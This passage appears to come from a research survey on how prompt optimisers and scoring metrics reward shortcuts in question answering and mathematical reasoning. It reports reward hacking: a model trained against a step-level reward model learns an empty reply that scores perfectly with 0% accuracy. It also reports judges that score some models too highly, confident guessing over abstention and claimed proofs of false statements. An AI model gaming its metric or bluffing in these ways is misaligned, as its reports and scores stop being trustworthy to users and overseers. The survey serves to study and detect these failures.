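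Researchers noticed such shortcuts in HotpotQA soon after its release in 2018. *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) could locate the answers to more than half of the questions by comparing each sentence with the question separately. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) reached an F1 of 67 with a model that read one paragraph at a time. In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) added documents that would lead a model that matched words to a wrong answer, while the right answer stayed valid, and the scores of strong models dropped significantly.

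A high evidence score can also come from a shortcut. *A Simple Yet Strong Pipeline for HotpotQA* (2020) scored sentences independently of one another and still beat all other systems that used the language model BERT. Its pipeline identified the supporting sentences more accurately when it ran a second time with its chosen answer as an input, so picking evidence to fit an answer improved the evidence score.

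The problem is worse in some datasets than in others. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* (2023) counted the questions that share telling words with the text around the answer. There were 151 among 715 questions (21%) from a HotpotQA sample, but only 56 among 5,791 (1%) from a similar dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA. Both counts cover only questions that go through an intermediate fact, such as a birthplace.

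Newer tests try to block the shortcuts. *CRiT-QA* starts from MuSiQue, a dataset that breaks each question into steps. An LLM replaces the answer to every step with a fictional one and rewrites the documents to match, so memory no longer helps. It then adds false trails that leave the correct chain at different steps and end in an answer of the right type. These are the exact-match scores, in per cent:

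| Documents provided | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original supporting paragraphs | 35.0 | 59.1 |
| Paragraphs with fictional facts | 24.8 | 50.9 |
| Fictional facts and false trails | 19.3 | 47.7 |
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The fictional facts account for most of the fall with both models. Some of the fall could come from faults in the rewritten documents or from models' tendency to reject false statements, so it does not measure shortcut use alone. Yun and colleagues also give a lower score, 44.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full dataset in their main results. *Omanic* (2026) instead provides 967 four-step questions with a reference answer for every step, so that a marker can see which step went wrong.

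The *CRiT-QA* experiments did not use an optimiser. Testing a prompt on such a dataset before and after optimisation would show whether a gain on HotpotQA came from combining information from different documents more effectively.

### Citations that the metric ignores

In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) directly tested how optimisation affects citations. They ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on HotpotQA with Claude Haiku 4.5. The starting prompt told the model to reply only with a JSON object, cite the titles of the supporting paragraphs, and write "UNANSWERABLE" if the documents did not contain the answer. The optimisers received only the exact-match score.

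The first results looked like a trade of citations for accuracy, but the output limit turned out to be the cause:

| Measure, in per cent or percentage points | Output limit | Start | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 200 tokens | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| Exact match | 1,024 tokens | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| Net rise in citation violations | 200 tokens | – | 22.3 | 41.6 | 10.7 |
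| Net rise in citation violations | 1,024 tokens | – | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Abstained after removal of the evidence | 200 tokens | 89.3 | 32.7 | 22.2 | 58.0 |
| Abstained after removal of the evidence | 1,024 tokens | 89.3 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 87.8 |

The optimised prompts led the model to write its reasoning before the JSON object. A 200-token limit cut off many responses before the object appeared, and Han and Kim had decided in advance to count these as violations. The truncated responses made up 98.4% of the new citation violations. With the higher limit, violations fell slightly below the starting level and exact match rose further. Han and Kim had not planned this second analysis, but truncation explains the data well, since every unreadable response was exactly 200 tokens long.

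The last two rows of the table report a source-removal test. Han and Kim deleted the supporting paragraphs from 150 questions, so the right reply was "UNANSWERABLE". When the model had enough room to finish its reply, it abstained about as often with the optimised prompts as with the original, so optimisation did not make it noticeably more likely to answer without evidence.

The citation check is much weaker. It requires at least one citation for an answerable question and tests whether every cited title appears in the input. In the Harrow Bridge example, it would pass output B, which cites the closure document for both dates. The study shows that the model still cited real documents after optimisation, but not whether those documents supported its answers.

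### When the metric includes evidence

Developers can build evidence checks into optimisation. In *DSPy Assertions*, Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues (2023) noticed that DSPy sometimes saved demonstrations with a right final answer but wrong intermediate outputs. Their method lets developers attach checks to a pipeline, which retries any step that fails and can keep failed runs out of the demonstrations. One of their four tasks required citations that were faithful to the retrieved text. On HotpotQA, checks on the length and repetition of search queries raised answer accuracy by 3.4% to 14.4%, so extra requirements do not always reduce accuracy.

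Han and Kim found that exact match fell when they gave a score of zero to any output that broke a requirement, including the citation rule. With the 200-token limit, GEPA scored 47.4%, down from 53.6% when only the answer counted, and TextGrad scored 37.7%, down from 51.7%. Both remained well above the starting prompt's 19.3%, but MIPROv2 made no progress and returned the starting prompt every time. The JSON rule probably explains much of the loss, because it penalised the reasoning that had helped the model answer. These runs don't isolate the effect of requiring better citations.

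Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, scored evidence support itself. Their system has an orchestrator, which plans the work and writes a report, and a researcher, which searches a fixed collection of news articles. GEPA optimised both prompts, with GPT-5.4 running the agent and GPT-5.5 proposing the edits. The metric for each report was

$$R = A\,(0.25L + 0.30T + 0.30F + 0.15N)$$

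*A* is 1 if the report contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. *L* is the share of citations whose links work, *T* the share whose sources are on topic, and *F* the share whose sources support the specific claim. *N* scores the numbering of the citations. GPT-5-mini judged whether sources were on topic, GPT-5.4-mini judged whether they supported the claims, and code checked the links and numbering. The answer check began with text matching and used GPT-5-mini only for near misses.

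Under these weights, a correct report with working, on-topic and neatly numbered citations scores 0.70 even if no citation supports the claim it is attached to.

Lumer and colleagues used 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for testing. No topic appeared in more than one set, so a fact memorised from a training article could not help on the test. The average test score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107 for the gain. Scores improved on 287 tasks and fell on 147. Two more runs with different random seeds gained 0.130 and 0.112.

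They broke down the first run's scores on 200 of the test tasks:

| Component | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.895 | 0.925 |
| Working links | 0.827 | 0.913 |
| On-topic sources | 0.804 | 0.898 |
| Factual support | 0.527 | 0.622 |
| Citation numbering | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Answer accuracy did not fall when the metric included evidence. The new prompt corrected 12 of the original's wrong answers but got 6 wrong that the original had got right, a difference small enough to be chance. Factual support improved more than any other component but still scored lowest, with 59 of the 200 tasks below 0.5. The most common problem the judge found was that a source was on the right topic but did not contain the specific fact. Broken links had almost disappeared.

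The six lost answers show a side effect of the new instructions, which told the agent to put its answer first. This usually helped, but it sometimes led the agent to commit to a wrong answer where it had hedged under the original prompt. Since a wrong answer scores zero, a report's score could fall from nearly 0.9 to 0. Giving credit for honest hedging might have discouraged this. Lumer and colleagues write that most regressions were of this kind, but that seems inconsistent with their counts. Scores fell on about 29% of the full test set, while only six of the 200 tasks (3%) lost a right answer. Those six were among the largest drops.

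The feedback seems to matter as much as the score. When GEPA received one overall number instead of comments on each component, the change on new tasks was −0.021, compared with +0.075 with the full feedback, though each figure is an average of only two runs. The comments led to rules that a developer could have written by hand, such as giving each claim its own citation and checking that the cited page supports it.

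The judges are a weaker part of the evidence. One of the researchers labelled 48 citations without seeing the judges' decisions, and the factual-support judge agreed with 80% of the 45 labels used in the comparison. In seven of the nine disagreements, the judge was too lenient and accepted sources that were only close to the topic, so true support after optimisation is probably somewhat below 0.62. The gain also appeared when Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company, rescored 12 tasks, so it is less likely to be only a quirk of OpenAI's judges.

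Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions with their answers and sources. GEPA's usual instructions encourage this because they call for niche facts, and *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) used a similar instruction when applying GEPA to another research agent. The list did not seem to help. Even on the 24 training questions, the winning prompt raised the score by only 0.090, about the same as on new topics, and the share of correct answers stayed at 92%.

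The list does let an agent post-rationalise in another way, by copying an answer from its prompt and then searching for an article that supports it. The report would still earn full marks for factual support. Lumer and colleagues did not remove or alter sources, so their scores measure whether sources support an answer but not whether the answer depends on them. Deleting the supporting article from the collection would test for dependence, because an agent that relied on the article should then abstain or change its answer.

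## Checks on whether the reasoning steps are valid

An answer can cite the right sources and still combine their facts incorrectly. Output C in the Harrow Bridge example did this but got full marks under exact match because its arithmetic errors cancelled out.

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* sorts solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, all from a small Qwen model, into six types. In the most common type, the model skips a necessary check, such as whether *x* could be zero before dividing by it. In another, a faulty method happens to give the right number, as when the model cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Other solutions generalise from a few cases, assume something convenient that turns out to be true, or make an error that doesn't affect the answer. In a "miracle step", the correct result appears suddenly, after steps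 that don't lead to it. This is harder to repair than a missing check, which may need only one more line, because there is no derivation to correct.

### Valid steps and the steps that produced the answer

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, turn step validity into a single score for the whole solution. With *V* = 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one, a solution *S* to problem *P* with steps *s*₁ to *sₙ* scores

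$$V(S) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} V(s_i \mid P, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

One invalid step makes the whole product zero, so longer solutions have more difficulty meeting this standard. If each of 20 steps has an independent 98% chance of being valid, the whole solution has only a 67% chance of being valid.

A model's reasoning steps can be valid without having produced its answer. For example, the model could recall "37 years" and then write a correct subtraction to justify it. A reader can check validity from the text alone, but testing whether the answer depended on a step requires an experiment, such as altering the step and letting the model continue.

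*Curing Miracle Steps* reports a related experiment in which the researchers made the model answer without written reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% for those with other types of flaws. Because 64 guesses is a lot, this shows that the model could often produce the correct answer without written steps, but not that it did so when it wrote its solutions.

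### Unsound demonstrations

Bootstrapping can save solutions with invalid steps as demonstrations if their final answers are correct. If, hypothetically, 15% of passing runs contain an invalid step, a set of four drawn independently from them has about a 48% chance (1 − 0.85⁴) of including at least one such run. The real share probably depends on how hard the task is. Suppose every sound run reaches the right answer, and one in five unsound runs does so by luck. If 80% of all runs are sound, 4 unsound runs pass for every 80 sound ones, so about 5% of passing runs are unsound. If only 20% are sound, 16 unsound runs pass for every 20 sound ones, and the share rises to 44%. Filtering by final answer is therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where developers have most reason to want good demonstrations.

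Faulty demonstrations don't always lower accuracy. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) tested prompts in which the researchers had written invalid reasoning into every demonstration. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) says earlier work found that invalid demonstrations had little effect. A model may pick up the format and step-by-step approach of a demonstration without copying its logic.

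The effect of errors in demonstrations varies with the task. In *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (2024), one wrong value in each demonstration barely affected GPT-3.5 on arithmetic. On logic problems that involve tracking a coin, the same change often broke the whole chain of reasoning.

The clearest evidence that faulty demonstrations do harm comes from an artificial task in *Training Nonlinear Transformers for Chain-of-Thought Inference* (2024). Each prompt had three demonstrations, and a response counted as correct only if all three of its steps were right. Accuracy was 100% with no faulty demonstrations or one, 56% with two, and 0% with three. In another test, which put the error in a different step and chose each wrong operation independently, two faulty demonstrations did no harm. This may be because independent errors differ, so the model has no consistent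 wrong pattern to copy. If so, a few unrelated errors in bootstrapped demonstrations may matter little, while a shortcut that the metric repeatedly rewards could be more damaging.

Explaining an error in a demonstration may also change how the error affects the model. *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) recommends adding an explanation whenever a demonstration includes wrong reasoning, because the wrong reasoning alone may confuse the model. Bootstrapping with exact match can't add these explanations because it treats every passing run as correct.

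### How often right answers have unsound reasoning

In early 2025, models that did well on final-answer competitions such as AIME did badly at writing proofs. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had experts grade models' proofs for the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). No model scored above 30%, and most scored below 5%. But USAMO problems are also harder than AIME problems, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading the reasoning.

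In a study by Guo and colleagues, mathematics graduate students checked the steps in solutions that two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote for 146 competition problems. The final answer was right for 80.1% of the problems, but the reasoning was sound for only 39.7%. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had a sound derivation.

The gap between answer accuracy and proof correctness also varies by model. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs graded by former olympiad contestants and others of similar standing. On problems with a final answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar answer accuracy. When a correct proof was also required, Gemini's score fell by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. An optimiser that compared these two models only on answer accuracy would miss most of this difference.

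Newer models write much better proofs. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO. The best model released before the 2025 contest had scored just under 5% on that year's problems. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 47.0% on the 2026 contest, so the improvement is uneven.

The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Fable 5 produced complete proofs for all six problems on the 2026 IMO. The graders gave 7 points for a complete argument and 0 if any essential step was missing. The report also shows that changing the program around a model can improve its proofs. GLM 5.2's score rose from 20.7 to 32.0 points out of 42 when it ran in AutoFyn instead of its developer's own coding agent, with no change to the model. The loop that wrote the proofs never received the grades, so the gain is less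 likely to have come from exploiting the grader.

A model with strong proof scores may still claim a proof when it has none. MathArena also includes false research-level statements that models are told to prove. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 71.7% of the time, compared with 37.7% for GPT-5.4 and 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Shortcuts on harder problems

A wider audit looks for shortcuts in maths, physics and chemistry. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, had a panel of LLM judges examine 3,528 solutions by eleven models. The judges flagged solutions that replaced the intended reasoning with a guess, a numerical search or a formula quoted from memory. These are some of the results, in per cent:

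| Model | Right answers | Right and not flagged | Share of right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 38.0 | 21.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 41.7 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 40.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 26.0 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 5.7 | 44.1 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first when only the answers are scored, but third of these five when flagged answers don't count. The judges flagged 2.2% of all solutions to easy problems and 37.4% of those to problems from Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4.1 has the highest share of flagged answers, which matters because many optimisation experiments, including GEPA's, use its smaller version or other models of modest ability.

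These figures do not measure invalid steps directly. In one flagged solution, the model was asked for six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found six primes with the right product. Every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so this proves the answer correct. Ren and colleagues flagged the solution because the search replaced the number theory that the problem was meant to test, which does not matter to someone who only needs the primes.

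The judges also missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions that experts labelled clean. Ren and colleagues call their shortcut rates lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms in the labelled sample. With the same error rates, though, false alarms would outnumber misses for any model that takes shortcuts in fewer than about 30% of its solutions. The reported rates for the stronger models could therefore be too high.

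Ren and colleagues also tried prompts that forbid shortcuts and let the model decline to answer. On hard problems, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the share of correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were correct and not flagged by the judges fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy came from flagged answers. An optimiser using exact match would reject such a prompt for losing eight points, even if its user would prefer the model to decline rather than make a lucky guess.

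### Using a language model to grade the steps

The obvious fix is to score the reasoning as well as the answer. LLM judges can do this fairly well when they only have to pass or fail a proof. In Dekoninck and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 89.3% of proofs, about as often as pairs of human graders agreed with each other (90.4%). *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open-weight judges matched expensive ones at 1% to 10% of the cost. Accepting a proof only when every vote was a pass made acceptances more reliable, but a majority vote missed fewer correct proofs.

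Selecting proofs with a judge can also produce real improvement. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and then choose one. Choosing by separate grades raised the share of proofs that humans accepted from 26% to 36%, and choosing by pairwise comparison raised it to 47%.

Partial credit is harder to assign. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to USAMO problems and tested 20 models as graders. None matched the agreement between two experts, which was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect and larger disagreements lower the score more. The experts gave the same mark only 58% of the time, so their marks are a noisy standard too.

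Judges can also score particular models too highly. In the MathArena results, human reviewers and GPT-5.4 both gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 47.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%. An optimiser using Gemini as its judge could have raised the score considerably without improving the proofs.

A second judge doesn't always catch flawed reasoning that the first one misses. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a Nemotron system that searched for proofs its own verifier would accept. An independent jury of models also graded the proofs, and its scores closely followed the verifier's throughout the run. Both credited the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, but the official IMO graders gave each of those only one point out of seven. The system still scored 30 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, so the verifier was useful on most problems.

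### Process reward models under pressure

A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a solution. It is cheaper to run at scale than a panel of large judges, and its scores can guide a search or serve as the reward in training. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two families of PRM, Skywork and Qwen, which turn step scores into a total in different ways:

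$$R_{\text{Skywork}} = r_n, \qquad R_{\text{Qwen}} = \min_i r_i$$

Here *rᵢ* is the score of step *i* and *n* is the last step. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, the Skywork rule gives 0.9 and the Qwen rule gives 0.2. Skywork's step scores estimate the chance that the solution will succeed, while Qwen's are meant to locate the first error.

Tiwari and colleagues applied three levels of pressure:

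| Level | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed edits | Reword a solution, or corrupt its logic | Rewording hardly changed the scores, but both PRMs missed some corrupted logic |
| Optimised text | Search for tokens that raise the score of a flawed solution | 100 tokens raised the small Skywork model's score on new problems from 0.31 to 0.92, but had little effect on the two larger PRMs |
| Reinforcement learning | Train a model to maximise the PRM's score | Scores rose above 0.8 with Skywork and to 1.0 with Qwen, while accuracy stayed below 4% |

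At the first level, inserting a false assumption lowered the average score by 0.78 with Qwen but by 0.15 with Skywork. The results for solutions paired with the wrong question are less clear, because the paper's text describes Skywork as better at detecting the mismatch but its table of averages shows a larger drop for Qwen.

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a small Qwen model on AIME problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. Under the Qwen PRM, the model learned to give the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This reply makes no mathematical claim and so contains no wrong step, and it earned a perfect score with 0% accuracy.

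Trained with the small Skywork PRM, the model wrote elaborate but mostly wrong solutions. To measure how much of the reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions to new problems without changing their mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model, so style accounted for 43% of the gain from training. The other 57% remained after the rewording, but the low accuracy suggests that much of it did not reflect correct reasoning either.

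These experiments changed the model's weights, not its prompt, so they don't show that a prompt optimiser would find the same exploits. The model was also too small to solve many AIME problems, so it had few legitimate ways to raise its score. However, a prompt could easily include an instruction to write one harmless sentence. A cruder metric, such as one that counts words shared with a reference explanation, would be even easier to exploit.

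Requiring a right answer as well as good step scores would block the empty reply, and Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining the two. It would not block fluent but invalid reasoning that reaches a right answer. Rubrics written for each problem may help. *Curing Miracle Steps* trained a model with a rubric-based reward and compared it with one rewarded only for right answers. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the share of problems with at least one soundly reasoned right answer rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, and miracle steps fell by 71%. This training also changed the model's weights, and a developer would need a rubric for every training problem.

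### Formal and executable checks

Formal proof checking removes the need to judge prose. In a language such as Lean, a proof is code, and a small program checks that every inference follows the rules, so fluent writing can't make an invalid inference pass.

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may differ from the original question. MathArena has a human expert check each formal statement in its set of research-level theorems. It also uses a tool called Comparator to stop a model from using Lean's syntax to change what the statement means.

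A valid proof can also contain irrelevant steps. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tests models on filling gaps in machine-checkable proofs. In its example, one of the removed steps was unnecessary to the proof. Any replacement for that step gets full credit, provided the completed proof reaches its goal.

The main drawback of using Lean as a metric is that many good arguments would score zero. On problems from the Putnam competition, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct prose proofs for almost 83%, while the best formal prover they considered solved less than 19%. In MathArena's 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 proved only 17% of the research-level theorems in Lean. An optimiser would have few successes to learn from, and might improve the model's Lean code more than its mathematics.

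Checking individual steps could give a more useful signal. *ProofGap* (2026) divides solutions to 3,015 exercises into 26,116 steps, each with a proof that Lean has verified. A metric built this way could credit each step that is proved. But a failed attempt to prove a step would not show that the step was invalid, because the model writing the Lean proofs might have missed a valid one.

Simpler programs can check intermediate results without a full proof. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a strict symbolic check with a small LLM judge on 400 responses to maths problems. The symbolic check accepted no wrong answers, which puts its true rate of false acceptance below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. Whenever the two disagreed, the judge had accepted a response that the symbolic check rejected. However, when the researchers examined responses that GPT-5.5 accepted and the symbolic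 check rejected, about 68% were either correct answers that the check could not parse or match, or cases with a faulty reference answer.

A lenient judge gives credit for unfinished work, so an optimiser can end up selecting prompts that produce long partial solutions. If a strict check rejects sound work in an unfamiliar format, the optimiser can instead favour prompts that standardise the format. The strict check is usually safer, because standardising the format does less harm than leaving solutions unfinished.

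These checks suit tasks whose steps have exact rules, such as algebra, formal logic, date calculations and some kinds of programming. A program could recompute the intervals in output C and find both errors. A developer needs a human or an LLM judge to decide whether a legal precedent applies to a new case, or whether two news reports together support a conclusion, though code can still check any arithmetic involved.

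## Checks on whether stated confidence is calibrated

Output D in the Harrow Bridge example had no reasoning steps to check, only a claim of 99% confidence. Judging whether such claims are calibrated requires the system's record over many questions, including those on which it abstains.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, any answer with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

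Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under right-or-wrong marking, abstaining is never a model's best response, however uncertain it is about the right answer. Adding a search tool doesn't change this, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing.

The usual repair is to deduct marks for wrong answers. With a penalty *L*, the expected score for answering is

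$$q - (1 - q)L$$

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold *t*, set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1 - t}$$

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. The 2025 paper gives 2 for 75%, which doesn't fit its formula. Giving credit of *t* for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970.

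Suppose a developer tries two prompts on the same 100 questions. With prompt A, the system answers 70 and gets 63 right. With prompt B, it answers all 100 and gets 69 right.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score with A (63 right, 7 wrong) | Score with B (69 right, 31 wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 63 | 69 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 61.25 | 61.25 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 56 | 38 |
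| 0.75 | 3 | 42 | −24 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0 | −210 |

An optimiser that maximises accuracy would keep B. At a threshold of 0.75, A scores far higher than B, and B scores lower than a system that never answers.

If both prompts give the same answers to the 70 questions that A attempts, only 6 of B's other 30 answers are right. That is a success rate of 20%, so the two scores are equal at a threshold of 0.20. B is better for a user who wants any lead worth checking, but a user who will act on the answer without checking it is better off with A.

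### Telling good abstention from frequent abstention

Two common measures of abstention are coverage, the share of questions answered, and risk, the share of answers that are wrong. A has 70% coverage and 10% risk, while B has 100% coverage and 31% risk. *I-CALM* (2026) points out that a model can reduce risk simply by refusing more often, so low risk alone is weak evidence of good judgement.

*I-CALM* therefore asks the model for a best guess after each abstention. If B's answers stand in for A's forced guesses, A abstained on 24 of the 31 questions it would have got wrong (77%) and on 6 of the 69 it would have got right (9%). Abstaining on 30 questions at random would cover about 30% of each group, so A's abstentions are well targeted.

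*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing risk at the same coverage. Here, the developer could rank B's answers by stated confidence and keep the top 70. If at least 63 of them were right, B with a confidence cut-off would be as good as A, and the developer could later move the cut-off without changing the prompt.

Some benchmarks label questions as answerable or unanswerable. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the system abstains, and abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that were warranted. Abstention F1 combines the two. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers 20 datasets, found that abstention precision was generally high and that more accurate models were not better at abstaining.

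The labels in *AbstentionBench* record whether a question has an answer, not whether the system can answer it correctly. A sensible abstention on a hard but answerable question therefore lowers precision. Abstentions are also detected imperfectly, because the benchmark uses a small Llama model as the judge. *TIAR* (2026) reports that this judge is 82.3% accurate against human labels, so an optimiser might raise the score by finding phrases that the judge misclassifies.

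### A near-ban on "unknown"

In one of the runs that Melcer and colleagues examined, an optimiser discouraged doubt on Web of Lies, a task in which the model must decide whether each of three characters tells the truth. Occasionally the clues don't settle whether a character is truthful, and the right answer for that character is "unknown".

In this run, an LLM critic scored each output from 0 to 100 and explained the score. The reference answers were used only to improve the critic's prompt, so a false statement by the critic could reach the optimiser uncorrected.

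The false statement came from a batch in which the task model had answered "unknown" throughout. For one puzzle, the critic wrote that the clues proved that all three characters, Raymond, Murphy and Sima, told the truth, but the clues left one of them undetermined. The critic's score of 0 was still fair, because "unknown" was wrong for the other two.

The next call turned this explanation into a general rule that the puzzles "are designed to have definitive answers". A further call recommended a warning against concluding "unknown" too early, and the optimiser added one. Two rewrites later, the prompt stated that the puzzles ALWAYS have definite answers and that any temptation to say "unknown" was a sign to dig deeper, though it still allowed "unknown" after an exhaustive search.

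The resulting prompt did particularly well on the test set. Melcer and colleagues divided the prompt into eight sections and tested versions that kept only one section or left one out, running each version five times. They single out the third section, which contains the warning, as affecting accuracy.

They call this "prevalence hacking" because the instruction improves results on the common answers by discouraging a rare one. In an invented example, "unknown" is the right answer to 5 of 100 puzzles, and the system gives it for 30, including those 5. Banning "unknown" turns all 30 into definite answers, of which 10 are right. Accuracy rises by five points, but the system now gets all 5 of the "unknown" puzzles wrong.

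Guessing may not explain all of the real gain. The third section also tells the model to test assumptions and explore each branch, which could help it solve puzzles it would otherwise have abandoned. The ablation removes the third section as a whole, so it doesn't separate the effect of this advice from that of the false claim, which also remains in other parts of the prompt. Melcer and colleagues chose this prompt because it performed well, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

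Some "unknown" answers may also be a side effect of offering the option. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" to the answer choices lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 78.4% to 53.0% on the FLD logic problems but barely changed it on the ARC science questions. An instruction that discourages "unknown" can therefore correct a real fault on some tasks.

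When Melcer and colleagues gave their optimiser the reference answers directly, its feedback had to allow for puzzles where "unknown" was right. The prompts typically advised trying several approaches before answering "unknown". This advice was more accurate, but the model often still gave up early and scored lower. False feedback did not prevent a gain, as in their experiments with wrong labels.

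An error penalty would not fix this metric, because "unknown" here is a claim about the puzzle and can be right or wrong. Reporting accuracy separately for the undetermined puzzles would show the loss. A developer who also wants the model to report when it cannot solve a puzzle needs to provide a separate reply for that.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the same incentive affects the development of language models in general. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses an LLM to grade responses, and its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains fabrications.

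Developers use such scores to choose models and training methods, so the pressure to guess remains even if they also test separately for fabrication. Kalai and colleagues therefore want mainstream benchmarks to state the threshold and penalty in each question. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

A peer-reviewed successor by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, includes an experiment on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice, and the system abstained if the same model judged the two answers inconsistent. The table shows average scores without and with this consistency check:

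| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Score with a penalty of 1, rule not stated | Score with a penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it raised every model's score when each wrong answer lost a point. Without the check, stating the rule in the prompt also raised all four models' scores, most of all Grok 4's, which rose from 0.02 to 0.22. A prompt optimiser could make the same edit, but it would
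 improve the score only under a metric that penalises wrong answers.

At the higher error penalties of 3 and 9, stating the rule was not enough. Without the check, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

In reply to the 2025 paper, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the link between marking and guessing was already familiar, and that the paper's new claim is that changes to training and evaluation could fix the problem. The 2026 paper itself describes error penalties as an established idea.

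A more serious objection is that models may not respond properly to a stated penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models given no further training failed to abstain as the penalty rose, although their calibration stayed stable. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, models did abstain more at higher thresholds, but the negative scores show that they still abstained too little.

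Models probably have some information about their likely errors. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o's confidence, measured from outside and calibrated on separate questions, closely tracked its error rate and was the best predictor of when the model abstained. The cause may therefore be that a model has a useful signal but applies the wrong cut-off for the stakes.

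The 2026 paper acknowledges that real users rarely state a threshold, so performance under explicit rules may not carry over to ordinary requests. This limitation matters less in a pipeline, where the developer can put the threshold in the prompt.

Optimising for accuracy doesn't always remove abstention, as Han and Kim's test with deleted evidence showed. The deep-research agent is a mild example of the opposite, as it hedged less after optimisation.

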